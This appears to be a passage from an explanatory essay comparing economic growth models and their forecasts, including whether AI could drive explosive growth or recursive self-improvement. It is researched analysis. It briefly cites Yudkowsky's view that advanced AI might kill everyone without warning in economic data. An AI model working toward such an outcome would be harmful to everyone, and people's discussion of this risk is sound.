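| 100 | 2.72 (1%) | 1.59 (0.25%) | 1.43 (0.13%) |
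| 200 | 7.39 (1%) | 1.91 (0.14%) | 1.53 (0.04%) |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.59 |

With a fixed number of researchers, technology improves forever, but more and more slowly. If the number of researchers shrinks, technology never gets more than 59% above its starting level.

The number of researchers can grow faster than population for a while, as more people get a good education and a larger share of them go into research, but neither trend can continue forever. Horii reports that Charles Jones therefore expects economic growth to end eventually. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Our World in Data's chart of UN projections shows population shrinking by 0.1% a year in 2100, much more slowly than in the table's last column.

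The decline could start sooner. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that projects population will peak in 2056, almost three decades before the UN's date.

### Is steady growth just the industrial era?

Under Hanson's model, the end of acceleration may need no special explanation. If industry is a growth mode with a constant rate, growth should be steady while that mode lasts, which is puzzling only if one expects hyperbolic growth. The 2% annual growth of the frontier economies since 1900 fits this well. World growth could have risen until the 1960s because industry was still spreading to new countries.

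One difficulty is that Hanson's modes describe total output, whereas the steady growth has been in frontier income per person. If total output naturally grew at a constant rate, income per person should have grown faster as population growth slowed. It didn't in the United States or in the world as a whole. Recent world growth has also been slower than either version of Hanson's model implies.

Anyone who accepts this reading must also explain why growth hasn't risen despite a 23-fold increase in research effort. The economist Pietro Peretto has proposed that when research becomes more productive, more firms enter the market and research effort is spread more thinly among them. Growth then stays constant without any parameter having to take an exact value. Davidson finds it implausible that, as the model implies, the number of firms would have to grow faster than population and a ban on new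 firms would send output to infinity in finite time. He gives the model only a little weight as a reason to expect exponential growth to last.

### Growth by constant amounts

If total factor productivity (TFP) rises by constant amounts, as in the data mentioned earlier, growth at the frontier has not been exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that American TFP has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. Annual growth was therefore about 2.5% at first, but only about 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled. Additive growth would produce the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists.

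Jones and colleagues fitted an additive and an exponential model to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict the years to 2019. The additive forecast stayed close to the actual figures, while the exponential one was much too high. They then tested ten-year forecasts from both models on data from 1890 to 2022, allowing each model's trend to change as new data came in. They initially gave the additive model a probability of only 10%. That probability changed little until about the 1970s, partly because growth before the First World War was too slow for the two models to differ much, and then rose to nearly 100%.

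Their results for other countries are similar. The additive model gave better ten-year forecasts in 22 of 23 countries. (The exception is Ireland in their text but Greece in their results table.) TFP also rose in a nearly straight line in South Korea and Taiwan during their years of "miracle growth", but the evidence for China was ambiguous.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the American result. Philippon simulated 5,000 economies with exponential growth. In only about 2% of them, the additive model outperformed the exponential one by as large a margin as in the real postwar data. Among those where growth happened to slow down, the share was about 4%. Jones and colleagues claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation and say they couldn't rule out a slight upward curve.

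Over longer periods, the amount added to TFP each year changes. Philippon uses British data before 1930 and American data afterwards to represent the frontier. He finds no growth before about 1650 and three periods of additive growth since then. The growth rates in this table follow from his yearly amounts, with TFP in 1930 set to 1.

| Period | Added to TFP each year | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
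|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.21% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.94% | 0.46% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

The early figures are rough because Philippon has no direct measure of TFP for those centuries. He infers it from British income per person, using assumptions he calls "heroic". The break around 1930 also coincides with his switch from British to American data. The American data alone show a break at about that time, but Jones and colleagues' estimate of the yearly amount rises by a factor of only about three and a half, not nine. The switch probably accounts for much of the difference.

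### A problem for both models

Additive growth contradicts the sequence of exponentials because the growth rate falls within each era instead of staying constant. It contradicts the hyperbola even more directly. If TFP rises by a constant amount b, its growth rate is b/A, which is the growth equation with B = −1. Firms also invest in more capital as TFP rises, so output per hour rises faster than TFP. With capital's share of output at one-third, B for output per hour is about −0.67, so its growth rate still falls as it rises.

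However, this finding applies only within an era, and growth still speeds up at the breaks between eras. In Philippon's simple model of both, TFP rises by a fixed amount each year until a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity, changes that amount. The chance of such a change is no more than 1% a year, and the new amount is proportional to the level of TFP at the time. This is like Hanson's model with straight lines instead of exponentials. At the three breaks, the new yearly amount was 0.35%, 0.94% and 4.4% of existing TFP. As with Hanson's modes, someone who compared only these starting rates might mistake the pattern for a hyperbola.

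Philippon concludes that new ideas add to existing knowledge but usually don't multiply it. If the 1930 break in American growth had come in 1910, GDP today would be about twice as high under exponential growth, but only about 15% higher under additive growth. He finds the smaller figure far more plausible.

He also infers that φ is zero, meaning that existing technology neither helps nor hinders new discoveries, but this follows only if the amount of research is constant. If research effort rose 23-fold while TFP rose nearly fivefold in equal yearly increments, φ would be about −2 (with a λ of 1). Additive growth is therefore consistent with ideas getting harder to find, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why research productivity has fallen.

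Horii objects that long-run growth can continue in Philippon's account only if new technologies raise the yearly amount exponentially. He proposes a way for measured GDP to grow steadily without anything else growing exponentially. Statisticians calculate growth by comparing the quantities of goods in two neighbouring years at the same prices, then multiply the yearly growth factors together to get the long-run series. Suppose the same number of new products appears every year, each gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people gradually stop spending money on the oldest. The measured growth rate can then stay constant even though no product's quantity or quality rises exponentially. In Horii's model, this can continue indefinitely with a constant population and a φ of zero, whereas in Charles Jones's model growth would fade away under those conditions.

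## What does each model predict for the future?

Present conditions suggest that world growth will slow. Population growth is falling, income per person in the richest countries rises at a steady rate, and poorer countries will have less catching up left to do. Roodman thinks these trends suggest growth of 2.5% a year or less this century. He calls this an inside view because it relies on the details of the present case. Extending either long-run model forward is an outside view, which relies on how much growth rates have changed in the past. Both models lead to an economy that grows many times faster than today's.

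### Singularity dates

The date when a hyperbola reaches infinity depends on which data it is fitted to and when those data end. These are Roodman's median dates for different samples, with the date from Hanson's smooth curve for comparison.

| Series | Data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP (Roodman's preferred) | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| The same, all figures lowered by HYDE's error margins | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2050 |
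| The same, all figures raised by HYDE's error margins | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2043 |
| GWP, annual data after 1950 | one million BCE to 2019 | 2060 |
| GWP, ten-yearly data after 1950 | one million BCE to 2019 | 2041 |
| GWP | 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
| GWP, De Long's figures | 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |
| World population | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |
| GWP, Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola | two million BCE to 2000 | 2004 |

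A median date means that half of the model's possible futures reach infinity earlier and half later. For the preferred sample, Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either way, or 2031 to 2063. This range covers only the imprecision in estimating the median and assumes that the model has the right form. On the same assumption, the chance that output never explodes is about one in 10^69. That is far too much certainty to base on 36 observations, especially with a model that has overestimated growth since the 1980s.

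Changing the ancient figures moves the predicted date of the singularity by only three or four years, but adding recent figures moves it much more. With data up to 2000, the singularity was predicted 31 years ahead, in about 2031. With data up to 2019, it was predicted 28 years ahead, in about 2047.

The dates of 2004 and 2022 have already passed. Hanson's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004, four years after his last observation, so by the rule for time left, growth in 2000 should have been 25% a year if B was 1, or 50% if B was 0.5. AI Impacts shows how much the predicted date would have varied in the past. Its trend implies a singularity between 1700 and 2000 if projected from the economy of 1–500 CE, around 2100 if projected from 500–1000, and in the late twentieth century if projected from 1300–1950.

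### The growth rate behind 2047

The rule for time left, 1/(B × growth rate), also shows what a singularity in 2047 would require. With a B of 0.55, an economy 28 years from infinity grows by

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5% a year

Actual growth in the 2010s was 3.6%. Starting from 3% instead leaves 61 years, which puts the singularity near 2080. The arithmetic is approximate because the rule ignores shocks, but it shows how sensitive the date is to the starting growth rate. The table covers the range of Roodman's four estimates of B for GWP.

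| Growth rate in 2019 | Date if B = 0.43 | Date if B = 0.55 | Date if B = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2135 | 2110 | 2098 |
| 3% | 2097 | 2080 | 2072 |
| 4% | 2077 | 2064 | 2059 |
| 6.5% | 2055 | 2047 | 2043 |

Roodman's dates are early because his model attributes the slow growth of recent decades to chance and predicts an immediate return to the growth rate it gives for an economy of this size. If the slowdown has a lasting cause, such as the demographic transition, the actual growth rate is a better starting point. Using it gives later dates, but they still depend on growth starting to rise again immediately. If growth stays at 3%, the predicted singularity is always 61 years away, so the date moves from 2080 when calculated from 2019 to 2087 when calculated from 2026.

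The smooth curve that Roodman draws to 2047 reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. For 2026 it gives roughly $130 trillion, with output growing by almost 9% a year. We estimate actual output at about $90 trillion by extending Roodman's 2019 figure at 3% a year, the average rate the IMF reports for the years to 2025.

The population date of 2175 fits current growth better, since it requires growth of only about 1.1% a year in 2019, close to the actual rate. But it requires that rate to rise from then on, whereas the UN expects the population to start shrinking in the 2080s.

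*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by a colleague of his, looks at when growth reaches 30% a year instead of when output becomes infinite. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043. By the rule, growth reaches that rate about six years before the singularity, so an economy growing at 3% in 2019 reaches 30% around 2074. According to the post, steady growth since 1880 is compatible with a possible explosion, since models in which ideas get harder to find allow for both. On that view, the hyperbolic forecast depends on something restoring the link between output and the number of researchers.

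### Hanson's next mode

Hanson treats past transitions as random draws from an unchanging distribution. He estimates how much faster the economy grew in each mode than in the one before, and how much output grew during that mode, then assumes that the next transition will resemble one of the earlier ones.

In his CES model, the industrial economy eventually doubles every 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Past modes grew 144, 152 and 246 times as fast as the ones before them. Dividing 329 weeks by each factor gives, apart from rounding, the doubling times he reports for the next mode: 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The sum-of-exponentials model gives a much less precise doubling time, anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years, because its past speedups range from 4-fold to 267-fold.

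His start dates depend on how he measures the length of a mode:

| Model | What stays similar across modes | Dates from economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | total increase in output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES | total increase in output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES | doublings while the mode is the largest part | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had passed before he published them. In the CES model, industry had already raised output by more than hunting or farming did, so the next mode was overdue. The later CES dates count only the doublings after 2020, when industry becomes the largest part of the economy in that model. If industry then doubles output 7.6 times, as farming did, at 6.3 years per doubling, that would take 48 years and give a date of about 2067.

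Two transitions between economic modes are a tiny sample, and Hanson gets a third speedup only by including the change from brain growth to hunting. His three speedups are similar in size, but with so few cases, that is weak evidence of how much such jumps vary.

The forecast also depends on a growth rate the world has never reached. If industry's full speed is its recent rate of one doubling every 19 years, industry is only 48 times as fast as farming, and the next mode would double every 4 to 21 weeks. Industry would then take 144 years to double 7.6 times, the number of times farming did, which puts the next mode in 2164, counting from 2020. But if industry has already reached full speed, the count should probably start much earlier than 2020.

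Hanson's forecasts changed considerably within a few years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post from June 1998, he said the next growth mode might arrive within about 50 years, with output doubling every one month to four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, a paper published the same month, he argued instead from the supply of and demand for investment, and put the change to fast growth roughly a century and a half away. The 2000 versions of his main paper put it within a century, with a doubling time of weeks or days. The historical record had hardly changed, so these differences mostly reflect his choice of method.

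### How the forecasts converge

Karnofsky points out in *a note on historical economic growth* that both models imply a dramatic acceleration this century and physical limits soon afterwards, although Hanson's dates extend into the next century. The models agree because they describe the same historical pattern. Hanson's CES model has an effective B (doublings in growth speed per doubling of output) of about 0.9, with 7.9 doublings in speed after 8.9 doublings of output under hunting, and 7.2 after 7.6 under farming. Its growth rate therefore rises with output almost as steeply as on a simple hyperbola, but in two large steps. The same ratio across all the modes in the sum-of-exponentials model is 13.9/19.4, or 0.72, which is within AI Impacts' range for GWP.

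If the pattern continued forever, Hanson's modes would also lead to a singularity. Suppose that every mode lasts for D doublings of output, that the present one has a doubling time of T, and that growth speeds up by a factor of 2^(BD) at each transition. Every mode then lasts a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one did, and the total time from the start of the present mode is

total time = D × T / (1 − 2^(−BD))

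This total is finite for any B above zero. If D is very small, 2^(−BD) is close to 1 − 0.69BD, and the total becomes T/(0.69B). Since T is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, this equals 1/(B × growth rate), the hyperbola's formula for the time left. A sequence of exponentials therefore becomes a hyperbola as its steps shrink toward zero.

The date depends heavily on the size of the steps. The table uses a B of 0.9 and a mode that starts with a doubling time of 19 years.

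| Doublings of output in each mode | Years from the start of the mode to infinity |
|---|---|
| close to zero (a hyperbola) | 30 |
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 4 | 83 |
| 8 | 153 |

If each mode lasts eight doublings, growth stays at its original rate for 152 of the 153 years. The next mode lasts about one year, and all the later ones together take a few days. Even without an infinite series of modes, one more jump of this size in the growth rate would make the economy unrecognisable almost immediately.

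### How much warning?

On a smooth hyperbola, growth speeds up for decades before it explodes. With a B of 0.55, growth that starts at 3% reaches 6% after 30 years, 12% after 45 and 30% after about 55. World growth of 6% would already be higher than in any decade on record, 24 years before growth reached 30%.

A new growth mode gives much less warning because growth stays near the old rate until the new sector is large enough to matter. Hanson illustrates this with a mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks and takes over as gradually as industry did. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041 (for example, from 5% to 5.3%). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years before 2040.

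Christiano proposed a test for how abrupt such a change would be. He expects world output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and an eight-year doubling before its first two-year one. He devised the test for arguments about how suddenly advanced AI would transform the world, a process called takeoff. He argues that takeoff will be gradual, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

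A smooth hyperbola passes the test for any B below 2. With a B of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, output doubles between 2034 and 2038, and the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until late 2043. Hanson's example fails. If growth is 5% beforehand, his CES formula implies that output rises by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Hanson gave his example a gradual transition, but the new mode grows so fast that it changes total growth while it is still a tiny share of the economy.

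Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied the same test to history. Using GWP estimates based mostly on De Long's, he checked whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BCE, though it had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years, and then it doubled again in only 1,000 years. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. This matches Hanson's finding that the transition to farming was sharp and the one to industry gradual, but both exceptions depend on some of the least reliable figures in the series.

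Economic output may also give no warning of an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, objects that growth might stay at 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. Output would then never grow at the explosive rates in Christiano's test.

### Could steady growth continue?

Unlike a hyperbola, Hanson's model allows the growth rate to stay constant for a long time. If the industrial growth mode has reached its full speed of one doubling every 19 years and lasts for eight doublings, growth could stay at that rate for about 150 years. This makes Hanson's forecast hard to refute, since a missed date could mean only that this mode is longer than the last.

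Hanson's equations don't guarantee another growth mode. His forecast is conditional on faster growth being possible, and he accepts that the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits. Roodman's fitted model almost rules out permanent stagnation, but he writes that although earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation, it's hard to know whether the current slowdown is permanent or a pause lasting about a century.

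### What could happen instead of infinity?

The equation reaches infinity only because it assumes that growth happens in infinitely many, infinitely small steps, with every improvement spreading around the world instantly. Roodman shows what happens when reinvestment takes time. An economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it adds one unit to every input, including technology, which doubles each input and quadruples output to 4. Over the next generation, it adds 4 units to each input, bringing each to 6, and output rises to 36. After another generation, output reaches 1,764. Growth keeps accelerating, but output is finite after any number of generations.

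With delays, output therefore doesn't become infinite in a finite time, but its growth is still explosive. Roodman suggests that the smooth equation may work well enough when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. How large output could become before delays slowed its growth would depend on how quickly people or machines could build things and adopt new ideas.

Physical limits are more fundamental. Roodman, following Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, argues that the usable energy reaching the economy from the sun and the earth's interior effectively caps output. Standard growth models omit this cap because they assume production leaves its inputs unchanged. Roodman allows that the value of output could in principle rise without limit, since output is worth whatever consumers think it is worth, but he considers this possibility academic.

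Hanson also expects any explosion to end quickly, because he thinks the economy would very likely reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most. Even a growth mode with a two-year doubling time would raise output about a million-fold in forty years. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, the same growth would take less than a year.

An economy might also collapse before it reached a ceiling. Roodman simulated this in his model with several inputs by letting natural resources, which had been fixed, renew themselves by 0.1% a year while production uses them up. At first the resources grow slowly, and the explosion comes about a thousand years earlier than with fixed resources. But as output takes off, production depletes the resources much faster than they can recover. Output then falls to zero, because the model can't produce anything without natural resources.

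Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration, so the simulation isn't evidence that a collapse is likely. People in his model also keep investing and depleting resources at the same rates during the collapse, when real people might conserve them or find substitutes. The simulation does show that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting infinite output. Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could move far from its present path in either direction.

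Even a small chance of an explosion has a large effect on average forecasts. Suppose output has a 99% chance of growing by 3% a year from 2026 to 2100, which would make it about nine times as large, and a 1% chance of becoming infinite. The median forecast is about nine times today's output, but the average is infinite. If physical limits cap the explosion at a million times today's output, the average is still about 10,000 times today's output, nearly all of it from the 1% case.

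## Could artificial intelligence bring the next acceleration?

Both schools most often name artificial intelligence (AI) as what could speed up growth again. Davidson, who starts from the hyperbolic account, gives explosive growth this century only a 2% chance if machines don't learn to do most human work. Hanson, who starts from growth modes, has written about machine intelligence since the late 1990s. In both accounts, AI matters because it would let the economy produce workers. The accounts differ on whether growth would then keep accelerating or settle at a new, much higher rate.

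### Workers that money can buy

In the hyperbolic account, the demographic transition broke the loop in which higher output led to more people and therefore more ideas. Davidson asks what would happen if a company announced robots that could do any human job more cheaply than a person. The labour force would then include robots, and a richer economy could build more of them. Some would do research, so higher output would again lead to more ideas.

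Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose technology improves by 1%. That raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in machines. If α is capital's share in production, the stock of machines ends up 1/(1−α)% larger. If β is capital's share in research, the extra machines raise research effort by β/(1−α)%. Repeating the 1% improvement at the same pace takes (1−φ)% more research effort, where φ again describes how past ideas affect new ones. Growth therefore speeds up if

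β / (1−α) > 1−φ

Davidson uses a φ of about −2, from research by Bloom and colleagues, so each 1% improvement requires 3% more effort than the last. In the table, the number of human workers is fixed and capital has the same share in production and research.

| Capital's share | Extra machines after a 1% improvement | Extra research effort | Effort required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (recent) | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3% |
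| 75% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 90% (machines do all the work) | 10% | 9% | 3% |

In the last row, the other 10% is the share of land and natural resources, which nobody can multiply. Today's economy is far from the threshold, but a fully automated one would be well past it, even if ideas stayed as hard to find as they are now.

Economists can track capital's share against the 75% threshold. The share had risen by about 5% in the twenty years before Davidson wrote, so it would have to rise much faster to reach 75% this century. He puts limited weight on this threshold because it comes from a production function that assumes one particular, fixed degree of ease in substituting machines for workers and vice versa. In more general models, the outcome depends on whether some number of machines, however large, can eventually replace any worker.

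### A standard model with a jump in it

Machine workers don't have to produce a hyperbola. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), as Davidson describes it, takes technological progress as given, so more research effort doesn't speed it up. If machines improve at a constant rate m and the number of human workers is fixed, output eventually grows at the rate

growth rate = m × a / (1−a)

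where a is the share of production that machines and other capital account for. With an m of 2% and a share of 40%, growth is 1.3% a year. If machines take over all human work and the share rises to 90%, growth is 18% a year, and it stays there. That is a jump between two growth modes, and it comes from a textbook model with one number changed.

Hanson's fuller version treats computers separately from other capital and assumes that their productivity doubles every two years. Full automation then raises growth from 4.3% a year to 45%, which doubles output in a little under two years. This speedup is about tenfold, far smaller than the past jumps he fitted. His model of machine intelligence therefore supports a two-week doubling time much less strongly than his reading of history does. In a later book (2016), he describes a digital economy that doubles every month.

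The speed comes partly from copying. Raising and training a person takes about two decades, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a trained program. A population of digital workers could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

A third kind of path lies between the jump and the hyperbola: growth accelerates without limit, but output stays finite at every date. The economist William Nordhaus studies a model with this result, in which machines can replace workers, technology improves at a constant rate, and no shortage of land or resources limits production. Suppose that, once machines do nearly everything, reinvestment initially adds 8% a year to the stock of machines, wear removes 5%, and technology improves by 2% a year. Output then grows by 5% a year. Better technology keeps raising the return on reinvestment, so growth rises to 30% a year, but this takes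 about 71 years. The kind of growth that follows if AI replaces human workers therefore depends on whether research responds to output and whether something fixed, such as land, limits production.

### Davidson's 30%

Davidson wrote his report in 2021 to check whether economics rules out the fast AI progress that his colleagues at Open Philanthropy expected. His 30% threshold for explosive growth is roughly ten times the recent growth rate of GWP. When he gives probabilities for this century, he uses income per person instead:

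| Growth of world income per person | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| No explosion, but above 5% a year for more than twenty years | 8% |
| Average between 1.5% and 5% a year | 25% |
| Average below 1.5% a year | 40% |

(The figures add up to 103% because he rounded them.) He thinks a slowdown is more likely than an explosion, and that continued steady growth is the least likely of the three.

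The 30% comes from a chain of guesses. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top human worker could do remotely. Given such an AI, he sees an 80% chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth and a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. The chance of explosive growth given such an AI is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Multiplying by 45% gives 27%, and explosive growth from other causes adds about one point, for a total of about 28%.

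The 25% is the weakest of these numbers, since Davidson writes that he did very little research on it. If the chance of a bottleneck were 75%, the total would fall to about 10%. He says he might have put the total at 15% or 60% on another day, and he is confident only that it is above 10%.

Economists' forecasts for the same century have been far more cautious. In 2018 Christensen and colleagues asked a panel of growth experts to forecast average growth in world income per person up to 2100. The experts' average estimate was 2.1% a year, and none gave even a 10% chance to growth above 6%. Davidson takes this seriously as evidence against his view, but notes that the survey supplied growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI. The experts also rated their expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10.

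Another common objection is that no country has sustained growth of much more than 10% a year. Davidson replies that someone in 1750 could have used the same argument to rule out growth of 3%. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the argument can fail. Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed the report, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with grows more slowly. Statisticians would then have to decide how much of the virtual output counts towards GWP.

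### The task nobody can automate

Machines have been taking over work for two centuries without any lasting acceleration of growth in the most advanced economies. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offer an explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production requires many tasks, all of them essential, so growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". Farming, for example, became vastly more productive, but once people had enough food they spent their money on other things, and farming shrank to a small part of the economy.

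Even a small share of work that machines can't speed up can limit how much output grows. Suppose a product takes an hour of work, and machines do 90% of that work a hundred times as fast while people do the rest at the old pace. The product then takes 6 minutes of human work and about half a minute of machine work, so output per hour rises about ninefold. The table gives the result for other cases.

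| Speed of the machines | Machines do 50% of the work | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

If people still have to do a tenth of the work, output can never rise more than tenfold, however good the machines become. At 30% a year, a tenfold increase takes less than nine years. If people have to do only a hundredth of the work, 30% growth could last more than seventeen years. As Davidson argues, an explosion can therefore begin before a bottleneck ends it. How long it lasts depends on how much work people still have to do and whether they can reorganise production to avoid that work.

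Some tasks may stay human because customers want a human carer, priest or athlete. Davidson doubts that this preference alone would hold back the world economy, because a single group without it could grow explosively. For the preference to hold back growth in the model, spending would also have to shift almost entirely to the human tasks. He finds it implausible that every government would let its share of spending on weapons and resources fall towards zero.

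The pace of automation also determines the shape of growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, say a tenth, growth rises to a higher constant rate, as in a new growth mode. If that fraction keeps rising, for example from a half to two-thirds to three-quarters, growth can keep accelerating, as in the hyperbolic model, provided technology also keeps improving. Neither the theory nor past automation shows which pattern to expect from AI.

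Aghion and his co-authors describe a second limit, for an economy in which machines do all the research but people still make the goods. Growth then accelerates only if φ is above zero. The estimate for the whole American economy is about −2, so automating research alone might not accelerate growth. But Davidson cites estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, the two fields that determine how cheaply anyone can produce more AI workers. He thinks fully automated research would also soon make it possible to automate the production of goods.

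Later work has mostly tried to pin down these limits. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers growth about ten times as fast as today's. It leaves open how strictly governments will regulate AI, how far physical bottlenecks will slow production, how much superhuman abilities are worth, and how fast automation could happen. The research institute Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a simulator that combines a model relating AI progress to computing power, a model relating AI to the tasks it can automate, and a growth model in which ideas get harder to find. Investment responds to conditions in the simulator, but expanding it quickly costs extra, so the economy can't build all its new data centres and factories at once. Users choose the assumptions and can test different policies, so *GATE* is more a tool for comparing scenarios than a forecast.

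### Nordhaus's tests

If machines were about to replace workers throughout the economy, the change should appear in economic statistics before growth exploded. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such signs in American data. According to Davidson, he used seven tests of productivity growth, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five showed no sign of an approaching singularity. The other two showed trends toward one, but these were so slow that extending them puts explosive growth around 2100.

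Nordhaus repeated three of the tests using figures for information technology. The results were slightly more favourable to a singularity, but none suggested that one would come within a few decades. His data ended in about 2014, before companies released the language models that now write much of their code. The tests are therefore good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by then, but they provide little evidence about systems that didn't exist yet. Nobody knows how many years of warning such statistics would give. Because of the tests, Davidson lowered his estimate for the years before 2040, but he hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

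### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Researchers can now measure the part of the loop inside AI companies, where AI systems help to build better AI systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this improvement would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability, as scored by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale.

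Past estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must make the AI systems useful enough to triple research effort again, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its engineers said in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when the models scored 16 points lower, studies had not clearly found any benefit, and one found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, a seven-point gain would not quite double research effort, short of the required tripling. Cunningham and colleagues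 conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, for which published estimates vary widely. The table recalculates the threshold for different assumptions.

| Algorithmic efficiency each year | Research effort each year | Gain required per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
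| 3.5 times | 3 times | 14% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts the improvement at tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled over the same period, the threshold would be 7%, and the reported gain of 9% would exceed it. But effort may have grown much faster than that recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether the gain exceeds the threshold.

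The fourfold figure, which comes from the engineers' own impressions, is also very likely an overestimate, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries. Writing code is only one part of research, and large experiments need computing power however quickly someone writes the code.

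Fast progress also doesn't prove that AI is driving its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the strength of this feedback against how quickly further progress gets harder. In the model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't change whether progress amplifies itself. The feedback can also pass the threshold for self-amplification before anyone can see an acceleration. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry as a whole can pass that threshold even if no single company has.

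Even a real acceleration might be brief or narrow. Suppose training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one step, the total only halves, and progress then depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. They also think AI could improve rapidly at work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but much more slowly at most other work. AI research could then accelerate without much effect on GWP.

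Forecasters are divided about how soon the acceleration might come. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that by 2029 effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. Clark has a financial interest in AI, but he also sees results that outsiders don't.

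### What has reached the economy so far

Outside AI companies, the effects are still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. That would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth, compared with world economic growth of about 3% a year since 2019.

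These expectations could be wrong, since executives know their own firms better than they know future AI systems. But history also suggests small effects. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, begins with the observation that electricity, modern chemistry and computers hardly changed the American growth rate. Besiroglu replies that AI is different because it could substitute for human labour, and that growth could then rise substantially, "at least for a while". His argument concerns AI that can do most jobs, so the small effects of present systems are only weak evidence against it. They are evidence, though, against the idea that explosive growth has already begun.

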